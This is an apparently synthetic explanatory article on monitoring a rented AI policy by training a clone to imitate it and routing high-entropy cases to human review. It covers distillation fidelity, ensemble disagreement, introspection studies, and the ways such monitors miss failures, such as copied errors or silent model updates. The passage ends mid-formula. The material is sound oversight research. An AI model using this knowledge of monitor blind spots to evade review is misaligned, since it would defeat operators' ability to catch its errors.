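# Predicting an AI policy's failures from the uncertainty of a model trained to imitate it

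## Watching one model through the uncertainty of another

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that tries to identify which of a model's outputs are likely to be wrong. Most methods take the estimate from the model itself, but a less common approach takes it from a second model trained to imitate the first. When the second model's uncertainty is high, the operator has someone check the first model's output.

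Suppose a garden centre puts an AI assistant on its website. Customers name a plant, and the assistant tells them to water it daily, weekly or monthly. The garden centre rents the assistant from a technology company and can see only the questions and answers. Some of the answers are wrong, and plants die as a result.

The assistant is a policy, meaning any system that maps inputs or states to answers or actions. A driving system that turns camera images into steering is also a policy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studies another kind, computer-use agents that take an instruction and a screenshot and return the point on the screen to click. The policy being watched is the original policy, or simply the original. A failure is an output of the original that is wrong by some outside standard. For the assistant, the standard is the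 head gardener's judgement; for the clicks, it was whether the point fell inside the box around the right button. When a system acts over many steps, a failure can also be a whole episode that does not achieve its task. The competence boundary divides the inputs that the original handles well from those on which it fails. The garden centre does not know where that boundary lies, and the second model is an attempt to find it from outside.

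### Building the alarm

The arrangement has four steps.

1. The garden centre logs customers' questions together with the original's answers. Nobody marks the answers right or wrong.
2. It trains a small model on the log to predict, from the question alone, which answer the original gave. This model is the clone.
3. Each new question goes to both models. The original produces the answer, and the clone produces a probability for each of the three possible answers.
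4. If the clone's probabilities are too spread out, the answer goes to a member of staff before it goes to the customer.

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out the probabilities are. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, output entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when every answer is equally likely (1.58 bits for three answers). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same kind of measure on language models whose internals are open, because it is simple and takes little compute. Asked about tomatoes, the clone might give daily 90%, weekly 8% and monthly 2%, an entropy of 0.54 bits. Asked about a pitcher plant, which hardly appears in the log, it might give 40%, 35% and 25%, or 1.56 bits. With the threshold at 1.2 bits, only the pitcher plant raises an alarm.

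Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, built the same thing for large language models such as GPT-4. They sent the original model 100 prompts, half from the question sets they meant to test on and half from general conversation, and kept ten answers to each. On these 1,000 examples they trained a clone about 1% of the original's size, stopping when a further network could no longer tell the clone's answers from the original's. To score a new question, the original answers it once, the clone processes the question and answer word by word, and the uncertainty score is calculated from the clone's least certain predictions. The choice of training answers matters when interpreting these scores, because the ten kept for each prompt were those that agreed best with one another in meaning, so the training data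 left out some of the original's own uncertainty.

Output entropy combines two kinds of uncertainty, and either can make it high. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training evidence, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reducible by adding more data. For example, the log contains almost nothing on pitcher plants, and a few hundred more exchanges about them would narrow the clone's prediction. Researchers call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric. Suppose the original, when asked about begonias, says daily half the time and weekly the other half. A clone trained on a thousand such exchanges will correctly predict an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, and another thousand exchanges will not lower that entropy.

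### Why go through a second model

The main reason to use a second model is that the leading companies have largely stopped providing the probabilities their language models compute for each word, which are the obvious place to look for uncertainty. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which is possible on the cheaper GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a page for developers moving software over from OpenAI, lists the request for log probabilities as "ignored" and the field that would hold them as "always empty". On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether their absence was a fault, and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Kumar's group compared 27 ways of estimating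 uncertainty on models with open weights, but because of such restrictions could run only 8 of them on the commercial models from these three companies.

Retraining the original to express doubt is often impossible too, since many commercial models may not allow it, as *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out. That leaves sampling, where the operator asks the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary. One well-known version, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning. *Pinocchio* estimates that it takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. For models that reason at length before answering, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) notes that each extra sample requires another full chain of reasoning. With a clone, most of the work comes at the start, when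 the operator collects the log and trains the clone. After that, the operator only runs a small model alongside each answer.

Asking the original model how confident it is takes less compute than training a clone. This worked poorly in 2023. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023), GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, so its confidence could not rank that half. Reasoning models seem to do better. Del and colleagues tested three of them and found that, on average, confidence stated once separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between two samples did, but less well than agreement among eight. However, when Lin and colleagues tested agents on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not reliably beat a baseline that used only the step number. A fair test of a clone should include stated confidence,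 because it takes almost no extra compute and is a real competitor, at least for single questions.

This applies only weakly when the operator has the model's weights, because the operator can read the probabilities directly. The operator then needs a clone only if the policy outputs no probabilities, as when a controller returns a single steering angle.

### What would it do, how sure is it, is it right?

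It is easy to run together three questions about the original:

- What would the original do with this input?
- How sure is the original?
- Is the original right?

Step 2 above trains the clone only on what the original would do. The training examples contain the original's answers, but not whether those answers are correct or what probabilities the original computed internally. The clone's uncertainty can therefore give only indirect evidence about the other two questions.

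For example, the original tells every customer to water orchids daily, which rots the roots. The log holds hundreds of these exchanges, and the clone gives "daily" a probability of 97%. That is an excellent prediction of what the original would say, and the original is also, as far as anyone can tell, quite sure. The clone's uncertainty therefore doesn't flag the mistake, which is a copied error: a consistent mistake that the clone reproduces with confidence. Raising the clone's fidelity, the rate at which its outputs match the original's, would not make the error easier to catch.

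Air plants cause the opposite error, a false alarm. They are rare in the log, so the clone is uncertain and the alarm goes off. But the original may have learned about air plants from botany texts that aren't in the garden centre's log, and its answer (weekly) is confident and correct. With begonias, the clone's even split does reflect uncertainty in the original, but the head gardener accepts either answer, so neither is a failure.

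Engineers have long used stand-in models of this sort and are usually clear about what the uncertainty refers to. A simulation of a structure may take hours to run, while a learned surrogate takes seconds. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) uses the surrogate's epistemic uncertainty to estimate how far its predictions are from the simulation's true outputs. If the uncertainty is large, an engineer has reason to run the slow simulation. The surrogate provides no evidence about whether the simulation describes the real structure.

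Direct access to the original would not settle whether its answers are correct either. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a language model's probabilities reflect how plausible an answer is under the training data, and need not relate to the task at hand. A popular misconception, for example, can have a high probability.

The alarm can predict failures only if the clone is uncertain on many of the same inputs where the original fails, enough for the overlap to be useful. The training doesn't guarantee this. It can happen because plants that are rare in the log were also rare in the data the original learned from, or because some questions are hard for any model. How often it happens has to be measured case by case.

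### Methods that resemble it

A surrogate is any separate model whose uncertainty is used in place of the original's. An uncloned surrogate is one that was not trained to imitate the original. Shrivastava and colleagues used one when they took answers from GPT-4 and confidence from Llama 2, an open model that they did not train on GPT-4's answers. They used Llama 2's confidence in its own answer, whatever GPT-4 had replied. The garden centre would be doing the same if it asked a rival firm's plant assistant how sure it was about pitcher plants. Because an uncloned surrogate has not learned from the original, any success in predicting the original's failures can only come from shared difficulty, the tendency of separately built models to fail on the same hard inputs. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) judged in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that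 the approach needed further validation.

A disagreement check flags an answer when a second model answers differently from the original, regardless of how confident either model is. On the pitcher plant, the clone's most likely answer might well match the original's, so a disagreement check would pass it while the entropy check flags it. On orchids, the disagreement check works better if the second model is not a clone, because a rival assistant that answers "weekly" exposes the mistake that the clone copied.

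A fourth method, used by Hayes and colleagues, trains a predictor on answers marked right or wrong. It learns to predict correctness directly, but someone has to mark the answers first. One model can combine this kind of training with imitation. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a surrogate built from the training logs of a reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns by trial and error). One component of the surrogate learns to copy the agent's actions. The surrogate also gives untested scenarios a failure score, using labels in the logs that show whether each past episode passed or failed. Without those labels, the surrogate could learn only to copy the agent, as the clone does.

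### Measuring whether the alarm works

Suppose the head gardener checks ten of the original's answers, and the garden centre lists them from the clone's most uncertain to its least.

| Plant | Clone's entropy (bits) | Original's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pitcher plant | 1.56 | wrong |
| Air plant | 1.45 | right |
| Venus flytrap | 1.31 | wrong |
| Begonia | 1.00 | right |
| Fuchsia | 0.85 | right |
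| Tomato | 0.54 | right |
| Orchid | 0.22 | wrong |
| Cactus | 0.15 | right |
| Basil | 0.12 | right |
| Lavender | 0.09 | right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. Three failures and seven successes make 21 pairs. The pitcher plant scores higher than all seven successes, the flytrap higher than six and the orchid higher than three, so the clone orders 16 of the 21 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.76. An AUROC of 1 would mean that every failure scored higher than every success, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

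Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the inputs that remain after the operator sets aside the least certain ones. Coverage is the share of inputs that remain. The original gets seven of the ten answers right, or 70%. At the 1.2-bit threshold, the three most uncertain plants go to staff, and six of the remaining seven answers are right, or 86%. Setting aside more plants does not always help. Accuracy falls to 80% when the garden centre sets aside the five most uncertain and to 75% when it sets aside six, because the wrong answer about the orchid remains while fewer correct answers do.

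Shrivastava and colleagues average selective accuracy over all levels of coverage and call the result AUC. This measure differs from AUROC, and the two can give very different impressions of the same scores. With random scores, their AUC equals the original's accuracy, so it starts high when the original is strong. GPT-4 was right on 73.5% of their questions. With Llama 2's confidence as the score, the AUC was 82.1% and the AUROC only 0.657. The AUC measures how accurate the whole arrangement is, while the AUROC measures how well the surrogate picks out mistakes and is therefore the better guide to the alarm itself.

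AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all the clone's entropies would leave it at 0.76. Calibration is a separate property, which Del and colleagues define to mean that answers given a confidence of 70% should be right about 70% of the time. Shrivastava and colleagues observe that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless as an alarm if it reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Entropy in bits is not a probability of failure, so it makes sense to test the ranking first. Testing either ranking or calibration requires someone to judge a sample of the original's answers. The clone can be trained without these labels, but the garden centre needs them to know whether its alarm is better than chance.

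## How closely a clone matches the original

A clone's uncertainty is informative about the original only to the extent that the clone behaves like it. The usual way to make one model behave like another is knowledge distillation, which engineers use mainly to compress a large model into a small one that needs less compute to run. Researchers call the original the teacher and the clone the student.

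### Training on the original's answers

The operator first chooses the inputs. The garden centre's log is a good start because its mix of questions resembles the mix the clone will receive later, and the garden centre could add questions about plants that customers rarely mention. Inputs far from anything customers ask are less useful. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained clones of image classifiers and found that adding random noise, or photographs from an unrelated dataset, made the clones worse on every measure.

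The operator also chooses how much of each answer to record. A hard output is the answer alone, such as "daily". A soft output is the probabilities that the original computed for daily, weekly and monthly.

Training then adjusts the clone to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the recorded ones. Let pᵢ be the original's probability for answer i and qᵢ the clone's. The cross-entropy loss is

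H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ

and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the same quantity minus the original's own entropy:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ/qᵢ) = H(p, q) − H(p)

The clone cannot change H(p), so both losses train it in the same direction. Suppose that for mint, the original assigns 90% to daily, 8% to weekly and 2% to monthly, while a half-trained clone assigns 80%, 15% and 5%. The cross-entropy is 0.595 bits. The original's entropy accounts for 0.541 bits of this, and the remaining 0.054 bits is the KL divergence, which further training could bring to zero.

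With a hard output, p is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for the others, so the loss is just −log₂ q for the recorded answer. If the log shows only that the original answered "daily" about mint, the clone's loss is 0.32 bits, and it would be lowest if the clone gave "daily" a probability of 100%. Hard outputs can still reveal the original's probabilities when a question recurs, as the one about begonias did, but when a question appears only once, the log doesn't show how likely the original was to answer differently.

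Soft outputs carry more information than hard ones, and engineers often soften them further by dividing both models' raw scores by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. At τ = 4, the original's 90%, 8% and 2% for mint become 52%, 28% and 20%, so the less likely answers count for more in the loss. At very high temperatures, the loss behaves like the squared difference between the two models' raw scores. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) found that clones trained on hard outputs were less accurate than those trained on soft ones, especially when training data were scarce. The garden centre sees only answers, so it must train its clone on hard outputs. The clones in the distillation experiments below learned from soft outputs, so an operator with only a log of plain text would probably get worse results.

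When the output is a number, such as a steering angle a, the usual loss is the squared error (a − â)², where â is the clone's prediction. The best prediction under this loss is the average of the original's actions on that input. So if the original passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the clone learns to steer straight at it.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Computer security has a name for copying a model through its answers: model extraction. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two things that an attacker might want from the copy. With inputs x drawn from some distribution D, and correct answers y, they are

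fidelity = Pr[clone(x) = original(x)]

accuracy = Pr[clone(x) = y]

where clone(x) and original(x) are each model's most likely answer. The two aims conflict wherever the original is wrong. A faithful clone of the garden centre's assistant recommends daily watering for orchids, and an accurate one does not. In one of Stanton's experiments, extra synthetic training images raised the clone's fidelity and lowered its accuracy. The conflict is weaker when data are scarce, since a clone that has seen very little is poor in both respects. Lanzillotta's group, which trained clones on as little as 2% of the original's data, found that fidelity and accuracy mostly rose together.

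Fidelity also depends on D. A clone that matches 95% of the original's answers to questions asked in summer may match far fewer in winter, when customers ask about different plants. Jagielski and colleagues prove that in the worst case no practical number of queries is enough to match a model everywhere. They construct small networks that output zero on all but a fraction of inputs. That fraction can be as low as 1 in pᵏ for a network 3k units wide, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. For an image with 256 brightness levels and k = 3, this is about one input in 17 million. An attacker who has not queried that region cannot tell that it exists. Real models are not built this way, but the proof rules out any general guarantee that a clone matches the original on inputs unlike those in the log.

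Fidelity can also be high without any imitation. Stanton and colleagues point out that two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was trained on the other, because both are often right. They therefore trained a control, a clone of a different original, and measured how often it agreed with the first original. It often agreed nearly as much as the real clone did. The garden centre could run the same check by cloning a rival's assistant. If its own clone matches the original on 85% of questions and the clone of the rival's assistant matches it on 83%, imitation has contributed very little, and any success of the alarm probably has some other source.

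### Why clones fall short

Stanton and colleagues tested whether a clone matches the original imperfectly because it is too small. They gave the clone the same architecture as the original, so that some setting of its weights was certain to match perfectly, and trained it only on the original's soft outputs, without correct labels.

On handwritten digits, with a very small network and plenty of images, the clone agreed with the original on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement between two larger networks with the same architecture stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images. When the original averaged the predictions of five networks, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement. Agreement was 85% to 88% on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and 86% to 91% on film reviews. Doubling the clone's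 depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points.

Too little data, or the wrong data, might also limit how closely a clone matches the original. The researchers split the training images in half, trained the original on one half, and trained clones on either half or both. Clones trained on images the original hadn't seen matched it more closely than clones trained on the same images as the original, which is encouraging for an operator whose log consists of new questions. But the best agreement was only about 85%.

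Strong evidence supports the remaining explanation, that training fails to find the matching weights. Clones disagreed with the original even on the images they had trained on. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the clone from a blend of random weights and the original's finished weights. When the original's weights made up 25% or less of the blend, the trained clone still disagreed substantially with the original. At 37.5%, agreement reached almost 100%. So a matching solution exists, but ordinary training does not find it from a distant starting point. An operator who rents the original cannot use the blending method because they do not have its weights.

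Lanzillotta and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects fidelity, using about six million synthetic images modelled on a ten-class photograph collection. They trained originals on 60,000 images and clones on anywhere from 2% of that number to 20 times as many. As the data grew, fidelity on the training images and fidelity on new images converged, with the gap roughly halving each time the data quadrupled. The value they converged on was below 100%, even when the clone was larger than the original. The researchers had not tuned the training settings, which they warn may account for part of the shortfall. Still, the result fits Stanton's diagnosis. A longer log doesn't make the clone exact, but it does make it about as faithful on new questions as on logged ones, provided they come from the same mix.

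A study cited in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) found a similar limit for attackers trying to copy a model. Even with the original's full training data and training settings, the copy's fidelity reached at most 93.4%. All these figures come from fairly small networks, mostly image classifiers, so they don't show what fidelity a clone of a modern language model would reach. They still make it unwise to assume that a large enough clone will match the original.

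### Exaggerated confidence

Fidelity compares only the most likely answers of the clone and the original, whereas an entropy alarm uses all of the clone's probabilities. A clone could agree with the original on every answer and still be far more or less certain.

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models' confidence on each input by plotting the probability the original gave its most likely answer against the probability the clone gave that same answer. Across more than 25 combinations of model and dataset, most clones exaggerated the original's confidence levels. They were often even less confident than the original on images where its confidence was low and, in most text settings, even more confident where its confidence was high. This happened even when the two models had identical architectures, and in most cases it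 was visible on the training data itself. Some text clones whose architecture differed from the original's deviated from it without following either pattern.

Nagarajan and colleagues start their explanation with a simple case, linear regression trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most neural networks. Gradient descent learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. After training for a time t, a model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern of strength λ. The clone learns from the original's outputs, in which the weak patterns are already incomplete, so the fraction it learns is the product of two such fractions. If the original learned 99% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one, a clone trained for the same time learns 98% of the strong pattern and 25% of the weak one. They argue, with experiments on neural networks, that this loss of weak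 patterns also produces the exaggerated confidence.

Exaggeration need not make an alarm worse. If the clone stretched every confidence in the same way, the inputs would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change. The stretching might even help by widening the gap between low-confidence and high-confidence inputs. But 1.2 bits of entropy in the clone is not equivalent to 1.2 bits in the original, so the garden centre cannot use one model's threshold for the other. In the plots, the inputs also scatter around the general trend, which changes their order.

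### What an outsider can learn from behaviour

Better training might close some of these gaps, but a harder limit would exist if the original's behaviour on new inputs depended on something that no record of its past behaviour reveals. Language model researchers have studied a version of this idea, called the privileged access hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines it as the hypothesis that a suitably prompted model can draw on internal information about itself that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour.

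Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the standard test in *Looking Inward*. They asked a language model about its own hypothetical answers. For example, they asked what the second character of its response would be if it were told to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would in fact write "Fuji", the right reply is "u". The model had to reply without first reasoning in writing. The researchers trained it on 30,000 such examples about itself, then trained a different model on the same number and mix of examples about the first. They tested both on types of task that neither had trained on. If behaviour records were the only source of information, the first model should have had no consistent advantage at predicting itself.

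Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted them correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples. Llama also estimated the probabilities of its own answers more accurately. On one task, its estimates differed from the true frequencies by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o, although neither model had seen any frequencies in training.

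Binder and colleagues suggest that the model runs part of its normal computation internally and reads the property off the result. This would explain why the advantage disappeared on long outputs such as film reviews, which a model cannot compute in a single step. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon an answer under hints or pushback, scoring 74.5% to GPT-4o's 76.5%.

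Later studies disagree about how far the advantage extends. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models explained themselves better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable, and that other models did better the more they resembled the model being explained. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a third model an explanation of one answer and had it predict the answers to closely related questions. Explanations from the model itself removed between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points more of the predictor's errors than explanations from other models. The advantage is small, and the other models had never trained on the target's records, so the result doesn't show that a clone would be at the same disadvantage.

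Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, did train the outsider, and found that it did as well as the insider for both models they tested. The task was to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would substantially change how often a model showed some behaviour, such as misreading a piece of code. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples about themselves and on the same number about each other. By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found an advantage for the insider with the same two models on a narrower version of the task, which asked whether removing a planted hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a broader task may need more training data before any private information starts to help.

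Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models could predict how often they would misbehave, or get things right, in different kinds of situation. They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, across nine evaluations and twelve models. Given its own record on other situations, a model predicted itself with an average correlation of 0.19, while an outside model given the same record reached 0.28. Training a model on its own record brought narrow improvements but also changed its behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training. A smaller study by Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also found that models were no better than outside models at judging whether the randomness setting behind their own sentences was high or low. No model beat chance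 on that test, so it is weak evidence either way.

Much of the disagreement may come from what the models had to predict. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a trained model can detect a property of one short answer because that property is present in the computation that produces the answer, while no single computation contains a rate across many situations. This fits Binder's successes and failures but doesn't explain the disagreement over planted hints, so the dispute remains open.

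A clone has to reproduce individual answers, which outsiders predicted worst. None of the outsiders was quite a clone, however. GPT-4o learned to answer questions about Llama's answers rather than to produce them. The alarm also doesn't require exact imitation, because the operator mainly wants to know which kinds of question the original gets wrong, and that is closer to the rates that Blandfort and Pawar measured. Their best predictor of those rates was the average of other models' measured rates, which used no record of the target. Its correlation was 0.53 overall and 0.83 for predicting which school and professional subjects are hard for a model. An outsider can therefore be quite useful for that purpose, though perhaps not because it has learned anything specific to the original.

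### Agreement where the original fails

Failures are usually a small share of all inputs, so average fidelity may reveal little about them. Suppose the garden centre's assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and the clone's most likely answer matches the assistant's on 950, for a fidelity of 95%. The clone could have copied every mistake or none of them, depending on whether the 50 disagreements all fall on the assistant's right answers or all on its wrong ones.

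Higher fidelity narrows the range, but undesirably, by raising the minimum number of mistakes the clone must have copied. At 99% fidelity there are only 10 disagreements, so the clone must have copied at least 40 of the 50 mistakes. In general, if fidelity is F and the failure rate is f, the clone copies at least a share 1 − (1 − F)/f of the failures. The clone must therefore have copied some errors whenever fidelity exceeds the original's accuracy.

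Real clones fall between the extremes. Stanton and colleagues report only the average agreement over all inputs, but their film-review results are enough to calculate agreement separately for reviews the original got right and reviews it got wrong. Each review is either positive or negative, so the models agree whenever both are wrong. If F is the overall rate of agreement, T the original's accuracy and S the clone's, then both models are right on a share (F + T + S − 1)/2 of the reviews. With a single network as the original, F was 86.5%, T was 79.4% and S was 80.4%, so both models were right on 73.1% of reviews and both wrong on 13.4%. The same calculation for all three of their originals gives the following rates of agreement.

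| Networks in the original | All reviews | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 92.1% | 64.9% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 93.4% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 93.8% | 77.1% |

The clones matched the original much less often where it was wrong. The single network's clone disagreed with 8% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones, so a disagreement was evidence of a mistake. But this clone still copied about two thirds of the mistakes, and the more faithful clones copied more. ImageNet has too many classes for an exact split, but the averages for its single-network original imply that the clone agreed with between 42% and 70% of the wrong answers and more than 90% of the right ones.

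A single fidelity figure therefore mostly describes the inputs that the original handles well. To learn about the rest, an operator has to grade a sample of the original's answers and measure the clone's agreement on the wrong ones separately. Even when the clone gives the same wrong answer as the original, it may do so with little confidence, as it might for the pitcher plant, and the alarm then still goes off.

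## What the clone's uncertainty measures

A clone's output entropy can be high because the original policy gives inconsistent answers, as it does on begonias, or because the log has too few records, as with pitcher plants. An operator has to distinguish these two causes to interpret an alarm.

### Indecision and missing records

One way to separate them is to train several clones, each on a different random sample of the log, and compare their predictions. Suppose the garden centre trains two clones and tests each on questions about begonias and about sundews, which only a few customers have mentioned.

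| | Begonia | Sundew |
|---|---|---|
| Clone A (daily / weekly) | 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% |
| Clone B (daily / weekly) | 50% / 50% | 10% / 90% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Average of the two clones' entropies | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Difference | 0 | 0.53 bits |

Both clones have seen hundreds of exchanges about begonias, and they agree that the original is split. On sundews each clone is fairly sure, but they saw different exchanges and are sure of opposite answers. In general, if pₖ is the prediction of clone k and p̄ is the average prediction of all K clones, then

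H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ) + disagreement

The average of the clones' entropies estimates how random the original policy's own choices are. The disagreement among the clones estimates epistemic uncertainty about the original, meaning how poorly the records determine what it would do. This disagreement is zero when all the clones give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. An operator with only one clone cannot tell how much of its entropy comes from the original's randomness and how much from epistemic uncertainty.

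### What a single clone's entropy contains

The clone's entropy reflects the original's indecision only if the logged answers were sampled according to the original's probabilities. If the technology company instead set the assistant to always give its most likely answer, an assistant that assigns 51% probability to daily watering and 49% to weekly would write "daily" every time, and a good clone would learn to predict "daily" with near certainty.

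Even with sampled answers, the clone's entropy tends to be too high on average. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that once cross-entropy training has settled, and for models that compute their probabilities in the usual way,

average H(clone) = average H(original) + average KL(original‖clone)

where the averages run over the training data. If the assistant's answers have an average entropy of 0.6 bits and imperfect imitation leaves a KL divergence of 0.2 bits, the clone's entropy averages 0.8 bits. The operator can see the 0.8, because it equals the clone's final training loss. Splitting it requires a separate estimate of the original's entropy, which the garden centre could get by asking the assistant a few of the same questions many times.

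The equation constrains only the average, so on any one question the clone may be more or less certain than the original. This is compatible with the exaggerated confidence that Nagarajan and colleagues observed. The equation also applies only to the data on which the clone last trained. When Zucchet and Linderman tested it on OLMo 2, a family of open language models, entropy closely matched training loss. After the models trained further on a second dataset, entropy and loss no longer matched on the first. So on questions unlike those in the log, the clone's entropy need not match the original's, even on average.

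If a log contains each question only once, a large enough clone can also memorise every answer. Its loss and entropy on the logged questions then fall towards zero, however much the original's answers vary. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) found a similar effect when they trained small clones of GPT-2, an early language model, on one sampled answer per biomedical question. The clones' answers varied noticeably less than the original's. In another of their experiments, where every clone had the same starting weights and training answers, the clones varied very slightly more than the original, so it is unclear whether clones generally vary less or more. The clones' variability followed the original's more closely when they were trained on five answers per question instead of one, with R² rising from 0.07 to 0.14. The relationship was still weak,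 though the models were small and old.

### Disagreement among several clones

The second signal, epistemic uncertainty, is easiest to see with numerical outputs. Suppose the garden centre also rents an irrigation controller, which reads the dryness of the soil and pours some number of litres. If clone k predicts μₖ(x) litres at dryness x, and μ(x) is the average prediction of all K clones, the ensemble variance is

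u(x) = (1/K) Σ (μₖ(x) − μ(x))²

If three clones predict 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 litres, their predictions have a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.19. The clones differ in their random starting weights, their training records, or both. They all have to fit the same outputs where records are plentiful, but their predictions can diverge where records are missing.

Ensembles have a fairly good record at flagging unfamiliar inputs. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained agents in two simulated environments and then altered the environments. The variance across ten output branches of one network reliably identified the altered situations, and it did better when the alterations were larger. Dropout, which needs less computation, switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its output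 changes. It did not reliably identify the altered situations. These agents were estimating their own uncertainty, so the result is about the estimation method, not clones specifically.

However, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that a finite number of networks need not give a meaningful variance on extreme inputs. The clones may all extrapolate in the same way. Cui and Pei prove an exact case of this for linear regression. Suppose the controller pours 0.5 litres plus 0.3 litres per unit of dryness, and each clone also fits a straight line. Any two different records are enough to recover the line, so all the clones agree at every level of dryness. This zero variance is correct if the controller follows the line everywhere. But the variance would also be zero if the controller shut off in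 extreme drought and the log contained no drought, even though every clone would then be wrong about extreme drought.

Clones can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the records. Cui and Pei slightly altered the starting weights of clones and retrained them on the same answers. Small networks trained from scratch barely changed, but language models already trained on other text ended up substantially different. If two language-model clones disagree, an operator should therefore check whether they also disagree on questions that are common in the log, where missing evidence can't be the explanation.

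*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports a different failure. It used an ensemble of three networks to predict what a scene would look like next as a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block across a table. The networks imitated the physics of the table rather than a policy, but their disagreement serves as an uncertainty estimate in the same way. Under familiar conditions, disagreement one step ahead ranked the errors in the block's predicted position well, with a rank correlation of 0.56, and identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. Fifteen steps ahead, the correlation fell to 0.22.

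Then the researchers changed the conditions partway through. When the floor became slippery, so that the block kept sliding after the robot stopped pushing, the networks' errors grew to 2.79 times their usual size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level, the largest rise of any change they made.

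Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the networks' failure to use motion. Each network received three consecutive frames, enough in principle to infer how the block was moving. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one removed all sign of motion, but changed errors by less than 3%, even on the slippery floor. Since none of the networks used motion, it could not make their predictions disagree. The researchers conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help unless its members also learned to use motion. The experiment covers one task and three ensemble members, each trained far less than the standard version of the model, although the standard version also ignored motion.

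For clones, the equivalent of a slippery floor is a change in the original that does not show in the inputs. If the technology company updates the assistant, customers keep asking the same questions, and the clones keep agreeing with one another about what the old version would have said. Khan and Šiljak found that the gap between the networks' prediction and the actual next frame did rise on the slippery floor, to 2.08 times its usual level. The garden centre can compute something similar, because it sees each of the assistant's answers and can check whether the clones predicted it.

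### Distance from the records

A Gaussian process gives an epistemic variance without training many clones. It starts from a probability distribution over all the functions that the original might be, and then conditions on the logged outputs. The operator supplies a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the original's outputs at two inputs are likely to resemble each other. After conditioning on logged inputs X, the variance at a new input x is

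σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

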